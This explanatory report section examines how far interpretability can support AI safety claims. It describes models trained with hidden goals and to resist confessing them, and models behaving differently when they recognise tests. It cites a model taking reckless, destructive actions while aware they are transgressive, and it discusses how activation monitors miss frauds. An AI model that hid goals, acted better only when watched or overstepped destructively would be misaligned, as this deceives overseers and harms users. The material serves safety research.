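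If researchers can't show that a large model has no hidden problems, they can at least measure how good they are at finding them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal. Teams of researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to discover it using different techniques, which the organisers could then compare. In one technique from this work, the investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because that message may contain information the model has learned to keep out of its replies. This technique doesn't require looking inside the network.

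A team that finds the planted goal has shown that its techniques can find a goal of that kind. Its success is much weaker evidence about what else the model contains, because the organisers can check the team's answer only against the goal they planted. If the model had learned a second goal by accident, the team could miss it and still be scored as fully correct.

One goal in one model is also a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a particular country. Many of the models readily revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to resist revealing it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

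| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus replies from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all used a second language model to write a wide variety of inputs, and none read activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour and then given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs helped little with any type of model.

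The design of the SAE tool may be partly responsible. It relied on 50 general prompts, so it might have missed a behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances. It also showed the agent only the places in a text where a language model judged that the active latents shared a theme, on the grounds that the others were probably noise. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could easily hide a latent for an unknown concept. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes didn't use a tool enough, or saw the evidence and didn't draw the right conclusion. The results therefore fairly measure how useful these tools were to this agent, but not how much information the activations contain.

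Different tools also helped with different behaviours. Petri is a program that tests models in long conversations, and giving the agent its results lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. But with those results, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 investigations that a model deferred too much to users, compared with 17 of 64 using chat alone. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, Petri's results reduced the number of successes from 60 to 37. An auditor who chose the tool with the best average would find some behaviours less reliably than with another tool.

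AuditBench also gives a rough idea of how much a failed search should reassure anyone. Suppose half of all models had a hidden behaviour like these, and an auditor using the best tool could always tell whether a guess was right. A search that found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour from 50% to about 30%. This estimate is optimistic in some ways, because a real auditor has no answer key, and the success rate for the hardest models is much lower than the 58% average. The estimate also applies only to behaviours that somebody thought to plant.

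Some researchers instead train models to report their own goals and reasoning. Barez and colleagues recommend using such reports to suggest what to investigate, but say the reports can't rule out a hidden objective.

### Evidence in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. For its recent cards, Anthropic has used interpretability to examine what a model represents during tests. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers added a direction to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being evaluated and see how it then behaved.

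All Things How, a technology site, reports a more worrying result from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7. In a standard audit, fewer than 1% of transcripts mentioned evaluation. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than in earlier models. Anthropic said this needed further work and released the model before fully resolving it.

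In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. According to the card, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them.

These are claims that a representation exists and, for Opus 4.7, that it affects behaviour. They could be wrong, for instance if suppressing awareness of evaluation also disturbed something else. But if they are right, discovering other features wouldn't overturn them.

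A reassuring result would be harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves just as well after researchers suppress a direction that represents its awareness of being tested. This is good evidence about its behaviour outside tests only if the model has no other representation of that information. If it also stored the information in a format the researchers hadn't found, it could still recognise the test and behave accordingly.

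### Complete explanations or useful partial ones

Two of the teams that have worked hardest on explaining whole networks have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems more directly. Barez and colleagues describe their position as holding that researchers can do valuable work without understanding a whole network. On this view, researchers should choose tasks that they can test on current models and that are likely to help make future ones safe, then use whatever methods work, including ones that don't examine the network's internals.

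Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but by December 2026 it was concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only what it writes may miss more. The team also investigates incidents of model misbehavior, and it often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that a complete explanation is impossible.

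Supporters of the more ambitious programme reply that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures in more advanced systems. Barez and colleagues take Leo Gao, first author on the OpenAI study of weight-sparse networks, as representative of this view. He accepts that current tools fall far short, but wants researchers to measure progress with tests they can already make headway on, and adopt stricter ones as their methods improve. This is a reasonable way to run a long research programme, but it isn't much help to a developer whose model is ready for release now.

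In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gave the ambitious side unexpected encouragement when he argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how he reinterpreted a neuron in an image model that had seemed to combine unrelated concepts, because it responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointy objects. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

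In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate of about 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata's claim that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Mowshowitz considers the work important but says some people have overstated it, partly because the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

If Cammarata is right, listing a network's features could be much easier than the superposition hypothesis suggests, because many of them would correspond to single neurons. Even by his percentages, a lot remains unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, 30% of the neurons is about 92,000, and he acknowledges that neurons with one main meaning may also have minor ones.

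According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda thinks people may be able to interpret part of a neuron's role but will struggle to show that they have found all of it. In his fanciful example, a neuron for pointy objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The number of combinations makes it difficult to check them all. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more.

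Others doubt that interpretability is worth the effort. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding could create false confidence and that interpretability could divert resources from other safety work. The AuditBench results support the second worry, since the best tools worked without examining the network's internals. Lindsey's point about unwritten reasoning partly answers it, because tools that depend on a model's output may become less effective.

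Gao and colleagues themselves raise the more fundamental possibility that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. More accurate explanations would then be longer, and might become too long to use. The successful cases so far can't settle this, because researchers have mostly chosen behaviours that looked simple.

### Claims that need a complete account

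Whether a safety claim needs a complete account of the network depends mostly on whether it says that something is present or absent.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Does it need a complete account? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents that someone is testing it | A representation that is active during tests and affects behaviour | No |
| The model has a particular hidden goal | Signs of the goal, confirmed by experiments on its behaviour | No |
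| A monitor catches most attempted frauds | A measured detection rate on varied and realistic attempts | No, but it needs evidence about what the monitor misses |
| The model rarely fails on ordinary requests | Tests on a large random sample of such requests | No |
| The model has no hidden goals | An account of everything that could act as a goal | Yes |
| The model will never deceive a user | An account of everything that could lead to deception, or a proof that covers every input | Yes |

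Developers can support the claim about ordinary requests without interpretability. If a model fails on none of 3,000 randomly chosen requests, they can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand. But this assumes that future requests resemble the sample and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If developers find a feature in the model that represents being tested, they have good reason to doubt the second assumption, so a single feature can undermine a claim of safety even when the list of known features is very incomplete.

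Monitors are an intermediate case. A developer who wants to detect fraud needs only one reliable sign of it, not a list of everything else the model represents. But absorption can make a latent used as that sign fail to activate on an arbitrary subset of cases, so the developer has to test the latent on many kinds of fraud. The detection rate will remain unknown for kinds nobody has thought of.

A developer who treats interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection can accept some misses if other safeguards might catch them. Suppose a monitor that reads activations misses 40% of attempted frauds and a separate check of the model's output misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, only 12% of frauds get past both, but the figure could be as high as 30% if the monitor also misses every fraud that the output check misses.
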